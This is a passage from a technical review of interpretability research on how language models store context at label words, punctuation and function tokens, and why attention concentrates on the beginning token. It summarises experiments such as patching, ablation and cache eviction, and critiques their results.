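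Cho and colleagues then tested whether label words are special in receiving such copies. For every token in every head, they measured the attention to the token immediately before it, scaled by the length of the text. On film reviews, they found no significant difference between label words and other words in any of the four models. The models pass information from one token to the next throughout the text, and label words benefit because they come right after a token that has encoded a whole review. This makes a dedicated mechanism for gathering information at labels unnecessary. However, the measure covers only attention weights, one step back, so it doesn't show that label words end up with no more information than their neighbours.

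In ablation tests by Cho and colleagues, Llama 3 8B got 68.6% of answers right with the full prompt. Cutting the connections from the example texts to their colons, in all layers, lowered accuracy by 30.6 percentage points, and cutting those from the label words to the final colon lowered it by 10.2. Cutting the same number of random connections lowered it by 1.6 and 0.1 points, respectively. But cutting the connection from each colon to its label word lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points. If information about the texts could reach the label words only through the colons, this cut should have lowered accuracy about as much as cutting the label words off from the final colon. There must be other routes, such as direct attention from the label word to the text.

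Wang and colleagues described label words as gathering information from the text. The large loss at the colons is more compatible with their results than Cho and colleagues suggest when they present it as a rebuttal. Wang and colleagues hid everything before the label word, including the colon, so their experiment can't show whether the label word gathers information directly from the text or through the colon.

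Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, questioned whether the model needs the relay. Setting a connection to zero removes the information about the review held at the colon, but also the signal that the prompt follows a template. They therefore used activation patching in Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, and disabled a connection by replacing the keys and values passing through it with those from a prompt that had the same separators but random words. Connections through the separators were almost dispensable in this test, and direct connections from each example's input to its output were largely sufficient. They caution that their prompt template differed from the one Cho and colleagues used, so both results may be correct.

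Bakalova and colleagues tested five tasks, including naming a country's capital and putting a verb into the past tense. On three of them, the model kept at least 85% of its accuracy with only three kinds of connection: from each example's input to its output, from the outputs to the final position, and from the new input to the final position. On naming capitals and capitalising words, it kept less than 60%. The model also needed connections between examples, from one input to the next or from one output to the next. Restoring these recovered at least 90% of the accuracy with ten examples. An answer word in the middle of a prompt can therefore contain information about earlier examples as well as its own.

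In these tasks, the final position can't copy its answer from an example, because the capital of a new country isn't among the capitals already given. Bakalova and colleagues replaced the information passed on by the answer words with information from other valid examples of the same task, and the model performed as well as before. The particular words could change as long as the relation between input and output stayed the same. In a classification prompt, by contrast, the answer is usually one of the label words, so the model needs to find the right one.

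### A key and a value at each label word

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced how a model finds the right label. They gave Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", so that the models could not guess the answer from a label's meaning. They measured the margin, which is the natural logarithm of a ratio: the correct label's probability divided by the other label's. Its unit is the nat. At a margin of 2 nats, the model gives the correct label about seven times the probability of the other.

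They describe each label token as a memory slot whose key is the class of the preceding sentence and whose value is the label itself. Two patching experiments in Qwen3-4B support this distinction between key and value.

Exchanging "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt changed the margin by −7.18 nats. Inserting the exchanged prompt's value vectors at the label tokens of the original prompt, in layers 21 to 29 only, reproduced 86% of that change. In the eight heads that attend most selectively to the labels, the values contributed −2.16 nats and the keys contributed +0.56 nats, which is in the opposite direction. So the label's identity affects the answer through the values.

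In the second experiment, the labels stayed the same, but one example's sentence was replaced with a sentence of the other class. This changed the margin by −2.87 nats, of which patching the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 accounted for −2.35. The main text attributes that figure to the keys, but the table of effects lists keys and values together. The same eight heads provide cleaner evidence, since their keys contributed −0.55 and their values +0.10. The effect in these heads clearly comes from the keys, but the heads account for only a fifth of the total effect.

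Replacing the sentence with another of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, which is within noise. So the only fact about its sentence that the label token contributes to the answer is the class. With two classes, a single direction in the hidden state is enough to encode this. The label token does aggregate information from the sentence, but much less than the word "summary" suggests.

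### One prompt, layer by layer

One of Gao and Gao's prompts has four examples and ends with the sentence "The steak rested before it was sliced" and an arrow. The expected answer is "foo".

| Line | Sentence | Value at the label token | Key at the label token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The omelet was folded over melted cheese | foo | Food |
| 2 | a wonderful, heartfelt film | bar | Praise |
| 3 | an absolute joy to read | bar | Praise |
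| 4 | The pancakes were stacked with syrup | foo | Food |

The layer numbers below are for Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, counted from zero.

In layers 1 to 9, sixteen heads detect repeated labels. At the second "bar" they attend to the first, and at the second "foo" they attend to line 1. The keys in the table appear only later, in layers 10 to 23, when about twenty writer heads add them by attending from each label token to the words of its own sentence. No single writer head accounts for more than 5% of the effect, but the top twenty together account for 64% to 92%.

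The final arrow receives two kinds of information. Heads in layers 20 to 23 attend evenly to the label tokens and signal that some label has repeated. Two other heads, in layers 22 and 23, supply the class of the new sentence, which is food. When Gao and Gao replaced the new sentence with one of the other class, these two heads accounted for 40% of the change in the margin.

Reader heads in layers 21 to 29 then match the arrow's query against the keys. The labels on lines 1 and 4 match, so the readers copy "foo". Gao and Gao count about ninety readers and argue that the model needs many because no single head can directly add more than 0.2 nats to the answer. Removing twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats in twelve-example prompts, while removing twenty random heads made no real difference. The last six layers turn the information collected by the readers into a prediction.

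Another two dozen heads make the model less likely to predict whichever label came last, which offsets the reader heads' bias toward recent examples. Here the last label, "foo", is also the correct answer, so these heads make the correct answer less likely.

The repeat signal acts as a gate on the readers. A reader that finds no use for the labels puts its attention on the first token. Gao and Gao describe the trade-off with a formula. If N labels are present and n of them match, the share of a reader's attention that goes to the matching ones is

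m = n·eᴸ / (n·eᴸ + (N − n) + r + eˢ)

where L is the attention score of a matching label, S is the score of the first token and r stands for everything else. The score of a non-matching label is set at zero, which makes its term 1. The gate lowers S relative to L. With four labels, two matches and the invented values L = 2, r = 2 and S = 1, the matching labels get 69% of the attention and the first token 13%. In one reader, head 11 of layer 29, the gate shifts the balance by 3.65. Adding that to S, as if the gate were closed, cuts the matching labels' share to 12% and raises the first token's to 85%.

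That head's measured behaviour is similar. Over 30 prompts like this one, it gave the first token 21% of its attention on average. Gao and Gao then changed the last two labels to "vex" and "baz", so that no label repeated, and the figure rose to 91%. With the original prompts, disabling the sixteen repeat detectors raised it only to 40%, and two other readers they examined did not shift their attention back to the first token at all.

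The gate is the least complete part of the account. The sixteen detectors explain about half of the signal, and Gao and Gao don't know where the rest comes from. When they added the signal artificially, only a quarter to a third of its effect on the answer went through the queries of the twenty readers they tested. The formula, which was fitted to twelve-example prompts, also worked fairly well on prompts with one example per class, but it overestimated the attention to matching labels in prompts with eighteen examples.

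Still, a training experiment by Gao and Gao suggests why a gate would exist. They trained small transformers from scratch, and no gate appeared when looking up the label was always the right strategy. When they made the answers unpredictable in prompts without repeated labels, a gate appeared in all four models that learned the task.

### Which layers do the gathering

The studies agree on the order of events but not on where they happen.

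| Study | Model | Gathering | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT2-XL, 48 layers | Early; blocking the first 5 layers has the largest effect | Layers 25 to 48 |
| Cho and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, 80 layers | On the colon up to about layer 28, on the label up to about 35 | Most accurate heads in layer 31 |
| Bakalova and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B | Exchange between examples mostly in the lower half | Mostly middle and upper layers |
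| Gao and Gao | Qwen3-4B, 36 layers | Layers 10 to 23 | Layers 21 to 29 |
| Gao and Gao | Llama-3.2-3B, 28 layers | Layers 7 to 20 | Layers 14 to 27 |

In Qwen3-4B, the writers begin more than a quarter of the way up the layers and end about two thirds of the way up, which is hard to call shallow. Wang and colleagues count everything from the midpoint onwards as deep, so by their definition a good part of the writing happens in deep layers. The last writers also overlap with the first readers. The result for Llama-3.2-3B is more direct because Gao and Gao patched one band of layers at a time. Changing a sentence shifted the margin by 0.23 nats. Layers 0 to 6 carried 0.02 of that, and the two middle bands carried 0.15 each.

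If the class arrives later, blocking five early layers of GPT2-XL may do so much damage because a label word needs its early context to gather anything afterwards. A writer head can attend from the label token to the sentence only if the label token's query fits. A label word cut off from its context in the first layers may contain no sign that it is a label, and so never attend back to its sentence in the middle layers. This would also explain why the isolated model stopped proposing topic words. However, GPT2-XL is a much older model than Qwen3-4B and may simply gather the class information earlier.

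The prompts also differ. Wang and colleagues mostly used one example per class, so no label repeated. Gao and Gao found that when arbitrary labels didn't repeat, the gate was closed and the right label was retrieved only about 20% of the time. But the labels given to GPT2-XL were real words, such as "Positive", and their meaning is a second source of information. Gao and Gao tested its effect by running the same prompts once with sensible labels and once with the labels swapped. Half the sum of the two margins is the part that follows the examples, and half the difference is the part that follows the meaning of the words. The two parts were about equal in all three models, with 2.7 to 2.9 nats for the examples and 2.2 to 2.7 nats for the meaning. The part that follows meaning doesn't pass through the label tokens' keys and values in the way described above, so when a model labels a good review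 "Positive", the anchors in the prompt may account for only about half of its confidence.

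## Punctuation as a carrier of sentence information

In a few-shot prompt, the colon before a label may encode the whole review, but it also appears at the same point in every example. Ordinary prose has no such template. The obvious place to look for sentence information there is the full stop, because under the causal mask it is the first token that can attend to the complete sentence. The models discussed here were not trained to store sentences in punctuation, unlike models trained to compress text into separators.

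### Recovering a sentence from its full stop

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole sentences from the hidden state of the full stop alone. They took this state at five depths in each of seven language models, including Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each depth, they trained a separate six-layer transformer to reproduce the preceding text from that one vector. They counted an output as correct only if it matched the text word for word.

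Sentences like "The spy helped the poet" were reconstructed perfectly from the hidden state at every layer tested, even the first. Accuracy was typically above 85% for lists of three to five nouns and above 50% for longer sentences with varied grammar. The hidden state must contain word order as well as words, since "The captain helped the baker" and "The baker helped the captain" use the same words.

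The simple sentences take little storage. The 80 occupations and 16 verbs allow about 100,000 sentences, which 17 bits are enough to tell apart. A list of five different nouns from the set of 300 takes about 41 bits. The hidden states contain between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers each.

McCoy and colleagues also approximated the hidden states as a sum of contributions, one for each word in its position. For the longer sentences, this approximation worked much better when it used a word's place counted from both ends of the sentence than when it used the word's grammatical role. The full stop therefore seems to hold the words and their order rather than a summary of the sentence. The experiment covered only full stops, so it doesn't show whether the last word of the sentence would have worked nearly as well. McCoy and colleagues also point out that they extracted the information with a newly trained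 network, so the language model itself may never use it.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, did compare different kinds of token. They combined a token's hidden states from all layers into one vector and trained a copy of the same model to reconstruct the preceding text from it. The score of token i is

Cᵢ = −log P(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the combined vector and w₁ to wᵢ₋₁ are the tokens before it. If the copy gives the three tokens before a comma probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the comma's score is 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 = 2.77. Lower scores mean a better reconstruction, and so more context in the hidden states.

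On random fragments of Wikipedia, punctuation and determiners (words such as "the") had the lowest (best) average scores in every OPT, Phi and Llama model that Razzhigaev and colleagues examined. Nouns were consistently among the worst. Some of this gap may come from the preceding text. The word before "the" is often "of" or "in", which is easy to guess, and the score doesn't subtract what the copy could have guessed without any hidden state. The score also pools all layers, so it can't show how early the context arrives.

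### Deleting punctuation from the text

Razzhigaev and colleagues next deleted these tokens from the input and measured accuracy on two tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects. BABILong-4k scatters a few relevant facts through up to 4,000 tokens of distracting text. The figures below are averages over Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Deleted from the input | MMLU | BABILong-4k |
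|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.3% | 38.7% |
| Articles | 39.3% | 37.3% |
| Punctuation | 39.2% | 34.8% |
| Stopwords (common function words) | 35.1% | 32.9% |
| Stopwords and punctuation | 34.1% | 31.6% |
| Whatever GPT-4o judged safe to delete | 38.0% | 34.2% |

Deleting punctuation lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on the exam and four on the long texts. But deletion can also change what the text means. Without its commas, "The manager, said the clerk, was late" means that the clerk was late. Text without full stops is also unlike most of a model's training data. Either difference could lower accuracy even if the hidden states of punctuation marks contained no information.

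To address the first worry, Razzhigaev and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to remove only the stopwords and punctuation whose loss would leave the meaning intact, and accuracy still fell. But in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on BABILong was lower after these selective edits than after deleting every stopword and punctuation mark. Lost context storage seems unlikely to cause that. GPT-4o may have dropped or altered something else in the long texts.

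Articles are determiners, which scored well for context, yet deleting articles hurt performance only slightly, and Llama-3-8B did no worse on BABILong without them. Either the context they held was unnecessary, or the model stored the same information elsewhere once they were gone. Distinguishing these possibilities requires changing the hidden states while leaving the text intact.

### Sentiment at commas and full stops

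*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) examines how models represent sentiment, meaning whether a passage is positive or negative. It reports that models represent sentiment largely along a single direction in the hidden state, so moving a state one way along it makes the model treat the text as more positive. Models encode sentiment along this direction at emotional words, but also at commas, full stops and some nouns.

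Their main test used short stories. In one, John hates parties, Mark loves them, and both are invited to a gala. The model then has to complete "John feels very". The researchers measured the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous". They used Pythia-2.8B, the smallest model they tried that could do the task.

They ran the model on a story and on its opposite, and replaced value vectors from one run with those from the other. In one version they replaced only the values at the commas after the two statements about parties. In another they replaced the values for the words before each comma but kept the commas' original values. They held all attention weights fixed so that the model could not stop attending to the altered commas.

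| Values replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole phrase, including its comma | −75% |
| Words before the comma, comma unchanged | −38% |
| Comma only | −37% |

One comma affected the answer about as much as all the words before it. This is evidence that commas aggregate information from the preceding words and that the model uses it, since the commas' values differed only because the words before them differed, and changing those values changed the answer.

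Consistent with this, several heads attended mainly to the comma after the statement about the right person, even when Tigges and colleagues multiplied the weights by the length of the value vectors, a correction that had made punctuation look unimportant in BERT. These heads moved the information to the second mention of the name and to the word "feels", where later heads picked it up. So the information also passed through tokens that weren't punctuation. On a simpler film-review task, GPT-2 small stored the corresponding summary at the word "movie".

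Punctuation seems to play a larger role as distance increases. In a variant where each statement ended in a full stop, Tigges and colleagues added irrelevant text about hats and bicycles after each statement. They compared the effect of patching the full stops with the effect of patching the phrases before them.

| Irrelevant tokens added | Effect of full stops relative to phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
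| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

At 22 tokens, the full stops mattered 15% more than the phrases. It isn't clear whether this ratio rose because the model used the full stops more or because it used the phrases less. Tigges and colleagues describe this result as a first step.

They also tried real film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Then they erased only the sentiment direction from the hidden states.

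| What they removed | Drop in logit difference | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, all tokens | 71% | 38 |
| Random directions, all tokens | under 1% | under 1 |
| Sentiment direction, commas only | 18% | 18 |
| Everything specific to each comma | 17% | 19 |

The last row shows the result of replacing each comma's hidden state with the average hidden state for commas. This had almost the same effect as erasing sentiment alone, which suggests that most of the information the model used from the commas in this task was sentiment.

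Tigges and colleagues say that commas account for nearly half of the effect. That is true for accuracy (18 of 38 points), but commas account for only a quarter of the effect on logit difference (18 of 71). Accuracy changes only when an answer switches between positive and negative, so a modest change can flip reviews that were close to the boundary. The random directions rule out general damage, but they leave open whether the same number of ordinary words would have mattered as much as the commas.

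The stated limitations include the small artificial datasets and the risk that the best method for finding the direction overfits one dataset. This is still better evidence than deletion provides, because every comma stays in the text.

### Necessity and sufficiency in three models

Facts and rules are harder to condense than sentiment, which is a single quantity. *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary et al., 2026) tested whether punctuation also carries facts and rules. It used RuleTaker, a set of small logic problems such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", with the possible answers true, false and unknown. Before fine-tuning on the task, GPT-2 small got 27% right, and DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Gemma 2B got about 45%. After fine-tuning, all three reached 93% to 96%.

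To test layer 7 on the problem about Harry, the experimenter runs the model normally up to that layer, sets some hidden states to zero, and lets the remaining layers run. Zeroing only the hidden states at the two full stops and the question mark tests whether the model needs them, which it does if accuracy collapses. Zeroing the hidden states at every other token tests whether those three are sufficient. If accuracy stays high, they already contain whatever the model still needs from the problem.

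The two results can differ. If the same fact is stored at a full stop and at the word before it, the full stop may be sufficient but not necessary, since the model can use the other copy. If an answer depends on a full stop and a noun together, both are necessary and neither is sufficient alone.

| Model | Layers where punctuation was sufficient | Layers where it was also necessary |
|---|---|---|
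| GPT-2 small | 7 to 11 | 7 to 11 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | First and last | First |
| Gemma 2B | 12, 15 and 17 | None |

An earlier workshop paper by Chauhan and Geiger, *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens*, reported that fine-tuned GPT-2 gathers information about rules and sentences at full stops. The comparison suggests that this doesn't hold for every model.

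Chauhan and colleagues tested the full stops and the question mark separately in GPT-2 and found that the question mark accounted for most of the late-layer effect. On its own, it was both necessary and sufficient in layer 4 and in the last five layers. Full stops were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4, and they were sufficient in layer 7. The researchers suggest that information moves from the full stops to the question mark around layer 7.

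However, the question mark ends the prompt, so GPT-2's answer probably comes from that token's hidden state. In the last layer, that state would then be necessary and sufficient by construction, as it would be for the last word of any prompt. DeepSeek and Gemma can't have produced their answers from that position, because zeroing it in the last layer would have ruined those answers too. Some of the difference between the models may therefore reflect which position each model's answer comes from, rather than how much information each stores in punctuation.

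Zeroing also has odd effects. In layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy was high when the question mark was the only token left, but low when only the full stops were missing. Restoring more of the other words made accuracy worse. Chauhan and colleagues think the extra tokens "dilute" the question mark. Whatever the reason, a token that is sufficient when others are zeroed may not be sufficient in the intact model.

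A less disruptive experiment gives better evidence about full stops. The researchers took a prompt that began "Dave is nice.", replaced the hidden state of its first full stop with the one from a prompt that began "Ben is purple.", and asked the model whether Ben was purple. DeepSeek answered as if it had been given the Ben prompt in a little over 20% of cases when the swap was in the earliest layers, about 60% when it was in layer 4, and about 20% when it was in later layers. GPT-2's rate also peaked in layer 4. In Gemma the swap had almost no effect.

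Swapping the words of the sentence instead, without the full stop, worked well in the first layers and then stopped working. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, the drop came at about the layer where swapping the full stop had its largest effect. We would expect this if information moves from the words to the full stop in the first few layers. The later fall in the full stop's effect would also fit if other tokens have already received its information by then, so that a swap comes too late. However, Chauhan and colleagues had expected the effect to stay high, and they call their explanations speculative.

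One of those explanations is that models with short context windows need to compress text earlier. The paper lists GPT-2's window as the smallest, followed by DeepSeek's and then Gemma's, but its table gives DeepSeek 16,000 tokens and Gemma 8,000. The models also differ in size, training data and how they represent position, so comparing three of them isn't enough to identify the cause. Gemma may spread the same information over many tokens. McCoy and colleagues recovered sentences from full stops in a later, larger Gemma model, which is consistent with the model storing a copy there without depending on it.

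### The function token hypothesis

*Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens* (Zhang, Lin and Li, 2025) extended the idea from punctuation to all the small, frequent words of a language. Its function token hypothesis holds that when a model runs, function tokens activate the features of the context that best predict the next token, and that during training, having to predict content words after function tokens drives the model to learn more features.

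One study defined function tokens by frequency. It added tokens to a set, starting with the most common in a billion-token sample of web text, until the set covered 40% of the sample. The resulting set had only 122 tokens, mostly punctuation, articles, prepositions and conjunctions.

Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what these tokens activate. This is a separate network that breaks a hidden state into a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many features match a recognisable concept, such as Russia or speaking Chinese. They ran about 5 million tokens through Gemma 2 9B and linked a token to a feature if it activated that feature at least once. The percentages are out of all the features that at least one token activated.

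| Tokens counted | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 23.2% | 51.3% | 37.2% |
| Full stop and comma | 32.0% | 62.5% | 49.8% |
| Ten most frequent tokens | 48.5% | 76.5% | 68.3% |

Half of all features in the middle of the model fire on a full stop at some point. But the measure favours common tokens, because a feature needs to fire only once to count. The 15 most common tokens made up 22.6% of the web sample, so the most common one must account for at least 1.5%. In 5 million tokens, that would give a feature roughly 75,000 chances to fire, against perhaps a few dozen for a rare noun. Comparing equal numbers of occurrences would have been fairer. The figures do show that the full stop's hidden state varies greatly with its context, unlike that of a fixed beginning token.

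Case studies with the chat version of the model show this on a small scale. In a prompt with an instruction to answer in Chinese and a question about the capital of Russia, the "speak Chinese" feature first fired on the word "Chinese" and the "Russia" feature on "Russia". Both fired again on later function tokens, such as "the" and a line break. When "UK" replaced "Russia", the UK feature fired on those same function tokens instead of the Russia feature.

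Zhang and colleagues also switched features on by hand at the line break that ended the prompt. When asked where Mount Fuji is, the model normally answered "Japan" in English. With the Chinese feature on, it gave the same answer in Chinese, and with the Russia feature on, it answered "Russia". The Russia feature also made it pick Moscow State University when asked to name a university. But the model predicts its first word from whatever token comes last, so a noun there might have worked just as well, which makes the experiment better evidence for the influence of the final position than for that of function tokens.

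The anchor-token account is about what a full stop supplies to later tokens, while the function token hypothesis is mainly about how a full stop helps predict the next token. A full stop could activate many features because almost anything can follow it, even if later tokens never use those features. Zhang and colleagues also cite the massive activations found at some delimiters as support, but an extremely large value isn't in itself a sign of stored context.

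### Adding commas and adding attention

In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya extended the hypothesis by proposing that function tokens form a relay, each carrying context over a limited distance to the next. They tested this by changing first the text and then the attention.

The first experiment replaced function tokens with line breaks and measured how much less probable a later target word became. The control replaced the same number of random content words. Replacing punctuation did more harm than the control at only 1 of 21 distances in LLaMA-3.2-1B and at none in GPT-2 or OPT-1.3B. Only replacing prepositions in OPT-1.3B clearly did more harm than the control, at 16 of 21 distances. The control is a demanding one because replacing a content word removes part of the meaning. Line breaks are also delimiters, so they may have served the same function as the punctuation they replaced.

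Next they inserted a comma wherever one content word directly followed another, treating these positions as approximate clause boundaries. The approximation is loose, since the rule would also put a comma in the middle of "stone bridge". As a control, they inserted the same number of random content words at random places.

Commas did better than random words, most clearly for targets 40 to 80 tokens away. At 80 tokens in GPT-2, commas lowered the target's probability by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for random words. The differences were significant in GPT-2 and OPT-1.3B over most of that range. Commas placed by this rule also worked better than commas placed every 10 or 20 tokens.

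It is harder to say whether the commas improved predictions or only did less damage than random words. Dangal and Shakya count a change of −0.007 in GPT-2 as slight harm, but they also count +0.003 in LLaMA-3.2-1B as slight harm. The results for LLaMA-3.2-3B are easier to interpret because they give the target's rank among all possible next tokens. At 50 tokens, commas moved the target up by 3,294 places on average, and random words moved it up by 280. This is an improvement, but in a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens it made almost no difference to the target's probability.

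The attention experiment added a constant δ to the score of every function token before the softmax:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + B)

where B is δ in the columns of function tokens and zero elsewhere. Dangal and Shakya tried values up to 2, in all layers and heads. At δ = 2, mean attention to function tokens five places back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Predictions didn't follow.

| Model | Effect of raising attention to function tokens |
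|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 worse at longer ones |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Up to 5.0 points worse, from two runs |

The rise in attention is smaller than the formula suggests. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its weight by 7.4 before the row is rescaled. If function tokens held 40% of a row's attention, they should end up with 83%, about double. An increase of about a fifth fits only if they already held most of the attention, or if the measurement included other tokens. Dangal and Shakya checked the increase only at a distance of five tokens, and they acknowledge that it may not have occurred at 40 to 90 tokens, where the lack of benefit matters most.

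They list other limits too. The insertion tests used four or five random seeds per model. Because the control words were inserted at random positions, the advantage of commas may come partly from where they were placed. All the models had at most 3.2 billion parameters and no chat training, and the texts were English Wikipedia articles cut to 512 tokens. Applying the same boost to every head could also hide a benefit in a few specialised heads.

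Dangal and Shakya find it paradoxical that adding commas helps while increasing attention to function tokens doesn't. They argue that a new comma adds a hidden state that can gather context, whereas extra attention only increases access to states that are already fixed. However, the states weren't entirely fixed, because the attention boost applied in every layer and so also changed what the function tokens took in. They conclude that a function token helps because of what the model computes in its hidden state, rather than because it draws a lot of attention.

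A full stop's contents reach later tokens only through attention, but a small weight on an informative value vector may be enough to pass on the information. More weight would then add nothing useful and would take attention away from other words. The comma experiments by Tigges and colleagues fit this explanation. When they changed only the contents of the commas and kept attention exactly as it was, the model's answers changed.

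A retrieval test by Dangal and Shakya also suggests that more attention to a fact doesn't mean better retrieval of it, though not for the reason they give. The models read four facts about invented names and had to rank the right name above the other three, which happens by chance a quarter of the time. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. This is the order that the decline in attention with distance would predict, since attention declines by 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 82% in OPT-1.3B, but Dangal and Shakya say it is the opposite. The better evidence is that both models scored only about 36% at 10 tokens, where average attention is several times higher. However, the spacing between the facts changed along with the distance, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

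To save memory, programs that shrink the key-value cache often keep the tokens with the most accumulated attention and delete the rest. This is a problem if attention received is a poor measure of what a token contributes. Dangal and Shakya warn that it could discard a token whose hidden state still matters.

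## Why the beginning token receives so much attention

A program that keeps the most-attended tokens in the cache will nearly always keep the beginning token. Under the causal mask, that token's hidden state is the same whatever text follows, so it attracts attention without containing any information about that text. Deleting it can still make a model's output useless.

### When the first tokens leave the cache

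Xiao and colleagues ran into this problem while trying to run language models on text of unlimited length. The simplest way to limit memory is a sliding window, which keeps the keys and values of only the latest tokens, for example the last 1,024, and drops the oldest as new ones arrive. They tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and measured perplexity. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely next tokens. Once the window no longer included the start of the book, the predictions became much worse, and perplexity reached 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens permanently, along with the latest 1,020, reduced it to 5.40.

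The damage varied a lot between models. The table shows perplexity on 400,000 tokens from a collection of books, with the total cache size held constant for each model.

| Model | Latest tokens only | First token kept | First four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

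In attention maps of Llama-2-7B averaged over 256 texts, the 4,096th token often gives more than half of its attention to the first token in layers above the first two. If the first token receives 80% of a later token's attention, deleting it makes the softmax denominator five times smaller and every remaining weight five times larger. The head then adds far more of the other tokens' values to its output than it did in training.

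To test whether the content of the first tokens mattered, Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four with line breaks. Llama-2-13B still attended to them heavily, and perplexity was 5.60, almost as good as with the original tokens. Delimiters often attract attention anyway, so line breaks are not an entirely neutral choice. Gu and colleagues ran a broader test by giving models sequences of random tokens. In LLaMA3-8B, 91% of heads still had a sink at the first token, compared with 99% on ordinary text.

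Xiao and colleagues turned the fix into a method called StreamingLLM and ran it on up to 4 million tokens. It keeps the model's predictions fluent but doesn't let the model use text that has been deleted from the cache. In one test, a version of Llama-2-7B had to retrieve facts from earlier in a long text, with a cache of four initial tokens and 2,044 recent ones. It got 75% right when the fact was 1,840 tokens back and 0% when the fact was 2,300 tokens back, outside the cache.

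Llama-2-7B needed several initial tokens, probably because its training sequences rarely started with the same one. Its training data had a beginning token before each paragraph, but cutting the data into equal chunks left a mostly random token at the start of each chunk. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained a small model with the same learned placeholder at the start of every text, and keeping that single token was enough. The model also depended more on this token. Its perplexity was 1,235 without the placeholder, compared with 27.87 for an ordinary model that lost its first tokens.

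### Surplus attention and a value close to zero

Xiao and colleagues attribute the beginning token's high attention to the softmax, which makes a head distribute all its attention even when nothing in the text is relevant. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified attention layer. In its artificial task, the correct output at most positions is zero, but the vectors of all ordinary tokens share a positive component, so no weighted average of them can be zero. The attention outside the beginning token can therefore be at most a constant times the largest permitted error, and if no error is permitted, the beginning token must receive all the attention.

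Gu and colleagues tested the softmax explanation by training language models without softmax. They used a sigmoid function, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so a head can give every token a weight near zero. In models of about 60 million parameters, the share of heads with a sink at the first token fell from 18.2% to 0.4%, and predictions were about as good as with softmax. At 1 billion parameters, the share fell from 45.1% to 2.5%. When they rescaled the sigmoid weights in the smaller models to sum to one, the share rose to 30.2%. The two smaller sigmoid models differed only in that rescaling, which is strong evidence that the sum-to-one rule is a cause of sinks.

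Softmax weights sum to 1, so a head must distribute all its attention even when no token is relevant. If it gives 95% to a token with an ordinary value vector, it still adds most of that vector to the output. To add almost nothing, it needs a token with a short value vector. The invented example below shows one head at the word "late" in "It was late", where no key matches the query. Its value vectors have two entries instead of the usual 64 or more.

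| Token | Score | Attention weight | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning token | 4 | 0.948 | (0.1, 0) |
| It | 0 | 0.017 | (3, 0) |
| was | 0 | 0.017 | (0, 3) |
| late | 0 | 0.017 | (3, 3) |

The three words share about 5% of the attention, and their average value is (2, 2). The head's output is

0.948 × (0.1, 0) + 0.052 × (2, 2) ≈ (0.20, 0.10)

which has a length of 0.22. Without the beginning token, each word would get a third of the attention and the output would be (2, 2), with a length of 2.83, nearly 13 times as long. Now suppose that "late" is what the head responds to and its score rises to 8. It takes 98% of the attention, and the output becomes (2.95, 2.95). The beginning token hardly interferes when there is something to find.

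*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes this as a gate. When the first token's value is close to zero, the head's output is approximately (1 − A₀) times what it would have produced from the other tokens alone, where A₀ is the weight on the first token. In the example, the gate (1 − A₀) is 0.052 when nothing matches and 0.98 when "late" does.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found a head that works this way in the first layer of Gemma 7B. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the beginning token otherwise. Among the tokens they plotted, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the beginning token the shortest. Other models also have a short value vector for the first token. Across the models in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026),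 the median ratio of its length to that of a typical value vector in the same head was between 0.05 and 0.30. The paper summarises this as 3 to 10 times shorter, although a ratio of 0.05 means 20 times.

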